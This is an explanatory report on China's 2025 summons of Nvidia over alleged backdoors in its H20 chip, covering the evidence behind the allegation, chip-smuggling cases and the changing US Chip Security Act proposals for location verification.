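# China's Backdoor Allegations Against Nvidia Chips and US Chip-Tracking Proposals

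## What is the H20, and why does Washington want to know where such chips are?

The H20 is an artificial-intelligence chip that the American company Nvidia designed for customers in China, limiting its performance to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over claims that outsiders could track the chip and shut it down remotely. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and Chinese authorities soon urged companies not to buy the H20.

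US officials feared that Nvidia's most powerful chips were reaching Chinese users who had no licence to receive them. The CAC's stated concern was that chips sold legally in China might give someone abroad some control over the computers that contain them. *Back to the Future*, a note on US chip policy from Rhodium Group, which studies the Chinese economy, lists among Beijing's tools the CAC's ability to restrict foreign technology in critical IT systems on cybersecurity or data-security grounds. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. It grants or refuses the licences that companies need to send controlled chips abroad, and it investigates when chips end up somewhere else.

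### The chip and its licences

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the same kind of arithmetic draws the images in video games. Firmware on the accelerator's board starts it up and manages its speed and power, and drivers on the host computer send it work. Nvidia writes and updates both. Customers receive much of the code in a compiled form that is hard for outsiders to inspect, so they have to trust Nvidia about part of what the product can do.

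Data centres need thousands of these chips because a large model does not fit in the memory of one, and training it on one would take centuries. Developers split the job across many chips that constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, also takes many chips because each can serve only a limited number of requests at once.

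The Commerce Department first imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia responded by releasing the H20 in late 2023. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia cut the chip's raw computing power so far that it is poorly suited to training large models, but gave it strong memory, which makes it good at inference. Chinese developers also liked Nvidia's programming tools, which were far easier to use than those of Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the computing power and other resources behind AI, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government stepped in.

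On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. In the Reuters report *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, Nellis and Freifeld wrote that the chip's fast connections were a concern because buyers might link many H20s into a supercomputer. The eventual charge, for unsold stock and purchase commitments, was $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion in the headline. For the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) also reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales made before the licence requirement and another $2.5 billion that it had been unable to ship. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales the following quarter.

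The block lasted three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia said it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it licences "will be granted". Fortune (2025) reported that Huang, who was in Beijing, also announced the news on Chinese state television. US officials disagreed on why they had reversed the policy. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the H20 was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. Officials also argued that a ban would let Huawei take over the Chinese market, and Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

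When the CAC summoned Nvidia, 17 days after the announcement, the company had been promised licences but had not received any. The first were granted in August 2025, according to a later Nvidia filing quoted by Capital Brief. At the time of the summons, the H20s running in Chinese data centres were ones that customers had obtained before the new policy.

### Where exported chips go

BIS makes its decision before a chip leaves, based on documents that name a buyer and a destination. The chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor, a freight company and a cloud provider, often in different countries, and any of them can pass it on. If it reaches a user or country for which the exporter had no authorisation, the trade calls this diversion. BIS has so few resources that a crackdown has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new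 export control battleground*. BIS also had no running record of who held which chips. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) was still recommending that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changed country or owner. Chinese law does not help either, because selling such chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI points out.

Researchers agree that chips are being diverted to China but disagree widely about how many. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced active routes through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page compares customs figures for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded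 $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. A gap that large suggests diversion but doesn't prove it, because customs figures often fail to match for innocent reasons.

Epoch AI's fullest estimate, in *Diversion and resale*, combines two calculations. One starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels, and scales up for cases that nobody caught. The other multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese grey market by the volume each one handles. The resulting estimate is that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip that US rules keep out of China.) The range is wide mainly because Epoch AI had to guess the share of smuggling that comes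 to light, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Even the low end is more computing power than China got from all the H20s it had legally imported before the April 2025 block, which came to 220,000 H100-equivalents.

The largest case so far shows how a diverted shipment can get past an inspector. On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered servers, purportedly for its own use. Super Micro allegedly shipped them through Taiwan to that company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. False records allegedly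 listed the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that news reports often give as the amount smuggled. They specifically trace at least $510 million of servers to China, all within a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the remaining servers went there, so Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

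The group allegedly hid the missing machines by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Super Micro's own auditors inspected some of these in August 2025. Before a later visit by the Commerce Department, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels would probably miss this. Supporters of electronic checks can point out that a replica carrying a real chip's serial number still has no working chip inside to respond to a test.

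Sun, one of the three men, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations against him remain unproven. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and its board's investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. But the company has disclosed a grand jury subpoena, as well as subpoenas and inquiries from several other authorities, including BIS, according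 to Gerut's *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (2026).

The indictment had a quick effect in Congress, where a House committee approved a bill a week later to make chipmakers do more against smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). But the restricted chips that prosecutors named were the B200, H100 and H200, all of them more powerful than the H20. A location reading in China would suggest that a B200 had been smuggled, but it would be expected for an H20 sold under licence to a Chinese company. The reading would not show who was using the H20 or for what. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats these as separate matters that need separate checks.

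### Five terms that the dispute runs together

Public debate about the H20 has mixed together flaws, hidden access, data reporting, tracking and "kill switches". These differ in who controls them and what the owner knows about them, and an ordinary phone can have all five.

| Term | Meaning | Example on a phone | Who controls it | Does the owner know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | An unintended flaw that an attacker could use | A bug lets a malformed picture message take over the phone | Nobody at first, then whoever finds it | Usually not, and often the maker does not know either |
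| Backdoor | A deliberate, undisclosed way to reach or control the device without the owner's consent | A programmer at the manufacturer leaves a secret login in the system software | Whoever planted it, and anyone who learns the method | No |
| Telemetry | Operating data that the device or its software reports to another computer | Crash reports and battery readings go to the manufacturer | The software's maker, though the owner can often switch it off | Usually, from the settings or the terms of use |
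| Location verification | A check that the device is where its owner says it is | A betting app confirms that the phone is in a country that allows betting | Whoever runs the check | Normally yes, since the check tests the owner's own claim |
| Remote shutdown | A function that lets someone other than the owner disable the device from a distance | A lender locks a phone bought on instalments when the payments stop | The lender, or anyone else who can send the command | Yes, if the contract mentions it |

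The lock in the last row is also a backdoor if the lender never disclosed it. Telemetry or a location check is also a backdoor if the maker conceals it and the owner never agreed to it.

Vulnerabilities and backdoors are harder to tell apart, because the difference is whether the programmer intended the weakness, and a planted weakness can look exactly like a mistake. Finding a flaw in Nvidia's software therefore doesn't prove that Nvidia put it there deliberately, and finding none doesn't fully rule out a backdoor. A flaw can also let outsiders misuse a legitimate function. If the lender's lock has a bug, for example, a stranger may be able to lock the phone.

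Telemetry can reveal a machine's location unintentionally, because a machine that reports to a distant server usually exposes its internet address. This is weak evidence of location if the owner wants to deceive, since they can block the reports or route them through another country. Location verification has to work even with such owners, and IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* requires a method to be secure against people with a strong motive to send false information.

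Remote shutdown is a separate capability from location tracking. Knowing that a chip is in Shenzhen doesn't let anyone turn it off, and IAPS describes regulators using location data for investigations and to find stolen or missing chips. But the same passage says other mechanisms on the chip might eventually let regulators remotely lock or throttle it if it turned up in a restricted place. A Chinese official who suspected that tracking would lead to remote shutdown could have found the idea in print a year before the summons.

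## What did China's cyberspace regulator allege, and what evidence did it give?

The CAC made its allegations in a one-paragraph notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates in full. The regulator said serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It also said US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It demanded that Nvidia explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it had sold in China and submit supporting documents. The CAC published no test results, named no experts and described no incident in which anyone had tracked or disabled an H20.

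### The claims in the notice

The opening claim is the most serious and the least specific. In the translation, serious security issues in Nvidia's chips have been "exposed", but the CAC did not say who exposed them, what they were or which models had them. State media used weaker wording in English. In the versions from China Daily and CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks, which is easier to defend because it requires only that someone made the allegation. Other retellings made the claim stronger. TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* added two claims that the CAC had not made, that H20 chips specifically "were found" to have serious vulnerabilities and that Nvidia's chips already incorporate tracking and shutdown functions.

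The claim about lawmakers is true. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, according to Asia Times, and eight House members introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The CAC named nobody, but it is safe to infer that it meant these people. CGTN, a state broadcaster, mentioned Cotton's bill and a remark by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, alongside the regulator's claims. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) also linked the summons to Foster's proposal.

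Neither chamber had passed the bill by the time of the summons. If anything, a demand that manufacturers add a function suggests that they are not yet using it. The CAC's wording also made the proposal sound more intrusive than it was. Its Chinese text, quoted in DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, said lawmakers want exported chips to have 追踪定位 ("tracking and positioning"), which suggests following a chip as it moves. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had told Reuters in May that the checks under discussion would show roughly which country a chip was in.

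Trivium China and Geopolitechs also point to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which the CAC did not cite. The plan, released the week before the summons, recommended that agencies explore "new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI hardware. The word "existing" gave Beijing a better reason for suspicion than the bill did, because it implied that some chips already had such features. The recommendation did not specify which features or chips.

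### Who the "US AI experts" might be

The claim about experts most likely came from a Reuters story of 5 May 2025, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. CGTN repeated Foster's remark almost word for word, directly after the CAC's sentence about experts, but this is only circumstantial evidence of what the regulator had read. The CAC may have counted Foster as both a lawmaker and an expert. He is a politician, but he called himself Congress's "chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist" in a statement released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats.

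Fist, whom Reuters named and quoted, is another candidate. In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed "on-chip governance", the use of security features on AI chips to reduce national security risks. *Secure, Governable Chips*, their report for the think tank CNAS (2024), stated that much of the necessary functionality was already widely deployed, including on cutting-edge AI chips. An article CNAS (2024) posted the same month noted that Nvidia's training chips already came with secure cryptographic modules. In a primer that December, CNAS (2024) pointed to related mechanisms in everyday use, such as Apple's iPhones blocking unauthorised applications and Google checking remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

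An official who read these papers could fairly conclude that American specialists thought the building blocks of a tracking system were already in place, though there is no public evidence that anyone at the CAC read them. A cryptographic module can help a chip prove its identity, but for tracking, someone would still have to write the software that sends the proof, install it on the owner's machine, and run a server that times the reply. Reuters reported that the technology existed but was not in broad use. The only working example it gave was Google, which tracks the chips in its own data centres and so has not opened a backdoor into anyone else's equipment.

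The claim about remote shutdown has much less support. Foster did want rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but Reuters described this as technologically more complex than checking a location. Foster said only that it was time for detailed talks with manufacturers about how they would do it. The 2024 IAPS paper on location verification had also treated remote locking as something that might eventually become possible. If these were the CAC's sources, it misread them in calling remote shutdown "mature," though the word reasonably summarizes what they said about location.

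### From "the technology exists" to "the H20 has it"

The CAC's demand concerned the H20, but its remarks about lawmakers and experts were about exported chips or Nvidia's chips in general. It did not assert that Nvidia had put a tracking or shutdown function into the H20, or give any reason to believe it had. Even if the technology for these functions is mature, that does not show that the H20 has them.

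To support its allegation, the regulator would have needed evidence about the H20 itself, such as firmware containing the relevant code, unexplained messages leaving an H20 server, or a demonstration in which someone disabled an H20 without its owner's help. It would also have needed to show that Nvidia had hidden the function from its customers.

The phrase "vulnerabilities and backdoors" also caused a problem by grouping accidental flaws with deliberate ones. Complex products nearly always have some flaws, so no chipmaker can honestly promise that its chips have none. Nvidia's denial that evening covered backdoors and remote access. If Nvidia had acknowledged an ordinary bug, it would have seemed to concede part of an accusation that also included sabotage.

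A later report also made the demand for documents sound stricter. The CAC had asked for materials relevant to the risks. Four days later, China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) described them as materials proving that the H20 posed no threat to Chinese users' data. Proving that something is absent from a product is very hard for a company, especially when it keeps much of the design secret.

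The CAC could still reasonably question Nvidia before it had proof, since a foreign government had just announced its interest in using features inside chips that Chinese customers could not fully inspect. Some Chinese commentators treated the matter as an open question, whereas the CAC had begun by treating serious security problems as established. Ma (2025), in *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, quoted Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, on what would follow "if" the chips had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, told Ma that companies could technically build tracking into chips, but that Nvidia's business would collapse if it had done so.

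### What a summons can do

The Chinese term for a summons is *yuetan*, a meeting at which a regulator demands explanations from a company. Chinese law does not normally treat it as a penalty, as Geopolitechs explains. The CAC cited three laws without giving article numbers. Geopolitechs identifies the articles that authorise summonses:

| Law | Article | What officials must have discovered | Whom they may summon | What they may require |
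|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | 56 | A significant security risk in a network, or a security incident | The legal representative or head of a network operator | Measures to correct the problem |
| Data Security Law | 44 | A significant security risk in data processing | The relevant organisations or individuals | Measures to correct the problem |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 64 | A significant risk in the processing of personal information, or a security incident | The legal representative or head of the organisation that processes the information | Measures to correct the problem; officials may also order an outside compliance audit instead of a summons |

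These provisions apply only loosely to a chip supplier. Nvidia's customers, not Nvidia, usually run the networks that use H20s and process the data. The Data Security Law is the easiest to apply, because "relevant organisations" could cover almost anyone. More importantly, all three articles apply once officials have discovered a significant risk or an incident. The legal basis for the summons therefore presupposed a discovery that the CAC did not disclose.

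Two of the laws allow officials to call in a company's top executive. The headline of Tang (2025), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, described Huang himself as being questioned, but the CAC's notice named only Nvidia.

The possible fines were tiny compared with Nvidia's quarterly H20 sales, which were in the billions of dollars. Under Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law, as it stood in July 2025, officials could order a supplier to act if it had failed to fix or report a known security flaw. If the supplier refused, or if harm resulted, they could fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $70,000 at most) and the manager responsible up to 100,000 yuan.

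A formal ban on purchases would require a different procedure, the cybersecurity review. Some companies have to apply for one themselves, such as online platforms that hold personal information on more than a million users and want to list abroad. The Cybersecurity Review Office can also start a review, with approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, if one of the 13 ministries and agencies in the system believes that a product or service may affect national security. If the product fails, operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, can no longer buy it.

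Chinese officials did not use the words "cybersecurity review" when they summoned Nvidia, according to Geopolitechs. Experts cited by TMTPost called the meeting an early supervisory step rather than a formal investigation. Nvidia was under formal investigation in China at the time in a separate antitrust case, which the State Administration for Market Regulation had opened in December 2024.

### The 2023 review of Micron

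The CAC used the longer procedure on Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 31 March 2023 it announced a cybersecurity review of the company's products, saying it aimed to secure the supply chain for critical infrastructure and prevent risks from "potential product vulnerabilities". On 21 May it ruled that Micron had failed the review.

Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to cut ties with Micron and remove its products from their supply chains. Geopolitechs reports that companies not covered by the restriction also became very cautious, and that Micron lost enough Chinese revenue that Senator Chuck Schumer and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with Beijing.

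Micron's verdict therefore had a defined legal effect, so its customers knew whether the restriction covered them. The summons set no such rule for Nvidia's customers, who had to judge how risky it was to buy a product that the regulator had publicly called suspect and might still review. Geopolitechs thought a review remained likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks and Nvidia failed to satisfy the CAC. If the H20 then failed the review, private companies might also hesitate to buy it. By 12 August, without a failed review, authorities had privately sent companies notices discouraging H20 use, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

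Not every Chinese accusation against an American chipmaker leads to a review. In 2024 the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry body with official backing, called for a comprehensive review of Intel's products, which it said had recurring vulnerabilities and high failure rates. When the regulator summoned Nvidia, the government had taken no substantial action on that request.

### What state media added in August

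Before the summons, on 21 July 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on the messaging app WeChat that some foreign-made chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. The ministry wrote that manufacturers could send a signal to switch on a camera or microphone, or to make the device collect data and send it back. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems. The passages that Geopolitechs translates concern foreign products in general and do not mention Nvidia.

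The first prominent attack on Nvidia by name came the day after the summons, in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. It publicly put the burden of proof on Nvidia by demanding "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence* adds that the commentary told Huang to act on what he had said. The commentary also warned of nightmare scenarios after a security breach and compared cybersecurity to the defence of national territory. These accounts don't mention any explanation of how a backdoor in the H20 would work.

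The newspaper never printed the commentary. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, traced it to the paper's commentary account on WeChat, where a young editor named Meng Fanzhe had published it with a video and an informal sign-off. He did not use the title "People's Daily commentator", which marks articles that convey the leadership's settled view. China Media Project concludes that the post was an attempt to unsettle Nvidia and did not carry the authority of a formal Party statement. It also says that perhaps every outlet covering the story missed this distinction. That is a little unfair, since both Reuters and Asia Business Daily reported that the piece had appeared on a social media account. But both credited it to "Chinese state media" in their headlines, and foreign readers could easily have taken it for a statement from the leadership.

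Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further on 10 August. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the account claimed that a hardware backdoor in Nvidia chips could allow functions including "remote shutdown". It also said the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and told readers they could choose not to buy it. Tech Edition's *Nvidia’s H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post also described software routes, and cited a 1992 US surveillance initiative and the bill introduced in May. The initiative and the bill are evidence about American intentions, and neither article mentions a test on an H20.

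The most detailed technical claims appeared in the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper in the *People's Daily* group. On 12 August, 马 and 武 (2025) interviewed Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (roughly, "Beware! There are plenty of ways to put a backdoor in a chip"). Zhou said that one chipmaker had added a small second processor, with its own operating system and means of communication, to supervise the main one. A flaw or a planted backdoor in that processor's software could give an intruder hidden control. He thought drivers offered an easier route, because they are complicated and customers rarely check every update thoroughly. A malicious driver could use WiFi information to locate a device and could record how long it had been running. The WiFi method suits a laptop better than an H20, since data-centre servers normally use cables.

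The threat intelligence centre of Qi An Xin, another Chinese security company, described how a kill switch might work. A special circuit in the chip's power-management unit could respond to a remote command by cutting the power, pushing the voltage into an unstable range or changing the clock speed. Alternatively, the code that starts the chip could check its location or authorisation, then either prevent it from starting or reduce its performance. Both designs are technically plausible, but the centre did not report finding either one in an H20.

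One of its historical examples is weaker than the centre suggested. In 2017 researchers at a Russian security company found a hidden setting that turns off Intel's Management Engine, a small controller built into the chipsets that accompany Intel's processors. The centre presented this as a "backdoor switch" that the US National Security Agency may have requested, but an agency worried about somebody else misusing the controller would want a way to turn it off.

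Zhou's most consequential argument was that American intelligence agencies could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's cooperation. He said intelligence personnel had broken into an American hard-disk company and put malicious code into the firmware of new drives. If Nvidia might not know what is in its own chips, only an examination of the hardware and software could settle the matter, not a denial from the company. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said in the same article that outsiders could not effectively reverse-engineer the chip in a short time because most of the design is secret and the key drivers and firmware are closed-source.

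On the central question, 马 and 武 added nothing to the CAC's notice. They repeated its sentence about American experts almost word for word, again without names. They also wrote that Foster wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up "remotely", a word that does not appear in Reuters' account of his plan. Independent commentators also went from arguing that such features were possible to suggesting that they might already exist. The technology columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted by Asia Times, argued that a backdoor was technically possible because Nvidia's chips have encrypted private areas, and that Nvidia "may have already" added tracking.

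### What became of the inquiry

By early December 2026, sixteen months after the summons, no finding, test result or notice of closure from the CAC had come to light, nor had any sign that it had followed the summons with a formal review of the H20. In a December 2025 report for a Taiwanese financial news site, 段 mentioned that the regulator had questioned Nvidia about backdoors, but reported no conclusion.

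The three articles on summonses, as Geopolitechs translates them, set no deadline and do not require officials to publish what they learn. The CAC may have accepted Nvidia's explanation, left the question open, or found something it preferred to keep secret. But it had made the accusation in public, and proof of a backdoor would have vindicated it. Liu's point about closed designs was a good reason to expect no answer within weeks, but it is a weaker explanation for sixteen months of silence, since the regulator could seek help from a large national security industry and had access to plenty of H20s.

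## What would the US chip-tracking proposals require?

When the CAC summoned Nvidia, no US law required exported chips to have location verification or required chipmakers to let anyone disable them. Three US proposals were under consideration: Representative Bill Foster's plan, the Chip Security Act and the recommendation in the AI Action Plan. Only Foster's plan included anything close to a remote shutdown, although the Chip Security Act left open the possibility of adding one later.

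### The proposals in July 2025

Foster's plan would have combined tracking with a block on starting unlicensed chips. At startup, each chip's firmware would have checked for a valid authorisation, and the chip would not have run without one.

A block of this kind can work as a remote shutdown if the authorisation expires and someone in the United States has to renew it, because that person can disable the chip by not renewing it. If the authorisation is permanent, the block stops a smuggled chip from working but gives nobody power over a chip that its owner bought legally. Foster had not settled on a design.

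Ten days after Reuters reported the plan, Foster joined the lead sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, and six other members in introducing the House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025). The eight sponsors were evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. The bill did not include Foster's proposal to block chips from starting up.

The Senate version of the *Chip Security Act*, dated 8 May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" on covered chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The bill did not specify how precise or frequent the checks had to be, or who would run them. The techniques had to be feasible on the day the bill became law, which ruled out waiting for a new kind of chip. Companies with export licences would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible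 information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

The bill could have led to a remote shutdown requirement, though it did not impose one itself. Within a year of enactment, Commerce and the Defense Department would have had to study "secondary" mechanisms to add to the location check. These included workload verification, meaning ways to check what kind of computation a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill doesn't explain that last phrase, but slowing down or disabling a smuggled chip would fit it. If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years of finishing the study, without another vote in Congress. Senator Tom Cotton's office said the longer timetable allowed for the years chipmakers need to develop a new generation of products.

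This clause gave Beijing a better argument about shutdown than anything in the CAC's notice, which attributed only a demand for tracking to lawmakers. The clause concerned illicitly acquired chips, but a manufacturer can't know in advance which chips will be smuggled, so it would have to build the shutdown function into all of them, including those it sold legally.

The AI Action Plan was much weaker. It recommended exploring location verification, but it placed no duty on any company and did not include remote shutdown. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has confirmed that the administration is actively exploring the idea.

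| Proposal | Stage on 31 July 2025 | Would it require location checks? | Would it require remote shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's plan | Described to Reuters | Yes | It would block unlicensed chips from starting; whether anyone could also disable a licensed chip depends on the design |
| Chip Security Act | Introduced in both chambers, passed by neither | Yes | No, but it required a study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which Commerce might then have had to mandate |
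| AI Action Plan | Published as administration policy | No, it recommended exploring them | No |

### Would the bill have covered the H20?

The bill defined the products it covered by their class on the US export control list rather than by name. The main classes were 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covered 3A001.z and 4A003.z, two related classes for products that are controlled for another reason but reach the same performance limits. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), the House text from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, uses the same definition. Whether the bill covered the H20 therefore depends on whether the chip was fast enough for class 3A090.

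The limits in force in May 2025 dated from October 2023 and used two numbers. Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Performance density is that total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H20's published speed is 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and both give the same total:

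296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 uses a cut-down version of the H100's silicon, which measures about 814 square millimetres. Its performance density is therefore:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

A data-centre chip could enter class 3A090 in four ways, and the H20 missed all of them.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Does the H20 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | No, its total is less than half of that |
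| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | No, its density is 2.9 |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | No, its total is 32 points too low |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | No, its density is 2.9 |

The H20 fell 1.3% short of the 2,400 threshold, as one would expect of a chip Nvidia designed to stay under the limits. The result doesn't depend much on the exact silicon area, which would have to be 740 square millimetres or less for the density to reach 3.2.

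The bill that Chinese officials cited against the H20 would probably not have applied to it. The April 2025 licence requirement doesn't change this, because the government imposed it by notifying Nvidia directly and left the limits of class 3A090 as they were. The bill would also have required a location check only before export or transfer, so H20s already in Chinese data centres would not have needed one unless their owners transferred them.

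Chinese officials still had some reason not to rely on these limits. The April notice had shown that Washington could put the H20 under export controls without changing the general thresholds. The bill also covered any successor or "substantially similar" class, so Commerce could have extended the bill to the H20 by creating a class for chips of that kind.

The bill matters more for the H200, a stronger chip that the US government later allowed into China case by case. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total of roughly 15,800, more than three times the highest limit. Any H200 that Nvidia exported to China after the rules took effect would need whatever check Commerce chose.

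### How the text changed

The House was already softening the bill when the CAC acted. A draft revision of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, doubled the main deadline to one year and listed ways to comply that involved no signal from the chip. In the substitute text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the requirement was no longer specifically about location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses, and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), summarises the committee's version.

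| | As introduced, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Classes 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" classes and any successors | The same classes, which Commerce could narrow to products marketed for AI data centres | Advanced AI chips, in the Congressional Budget Office's summary |
| What the check must show | Where the chip is | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
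| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits or inventories, certification by a US company that controls the chips, ping-based checks, or another method that Commerce accepts | A similar menu, including on-site audits, attestations and ping-based checks, from which Commerce chooses |
| Main deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
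| Reports to BIS | Licence holders report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | A report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted |
| Later mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require what it finds appropriate within two more years | Study within two years; Commerce must still require what it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require what it finds appropriate within two more years |

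The original bill would have required companies to fit each chip with something that verified its location. The most important addition in the later versions is on-site audits, which would let Commerce accept an inspector's visit to a data centre to count the machines. A US cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad could instead certify that all its chips were accounted for, provided it kept continuous and secure control of them. The later versions also allow ping-based checks as one of several options. In these checks, a trusted server times a chip's reply to a message to calculate the maximum distance to the chip. News reports that call the bill a "tracking" requirement are therefore accurate for May 2025 but only partly accurate for 2026.

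Audits are also easier for smugglers to defeat. Rehman, a blogger who professes no legal experience, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case support this concern.

The committee's version would make the reporting duty stricter in one respect. Licence holders would have to report when a check failed to confirm that nothing was wrong, rather than only when they learned of a problem, as in the original version. A chip that stopped responding could trigger a report even without any sign of smuggling, although companies would first get a reasonable time to investigate and make repairs. This closes an obvious gap, because a smuggler can easily stop a chip from responding.

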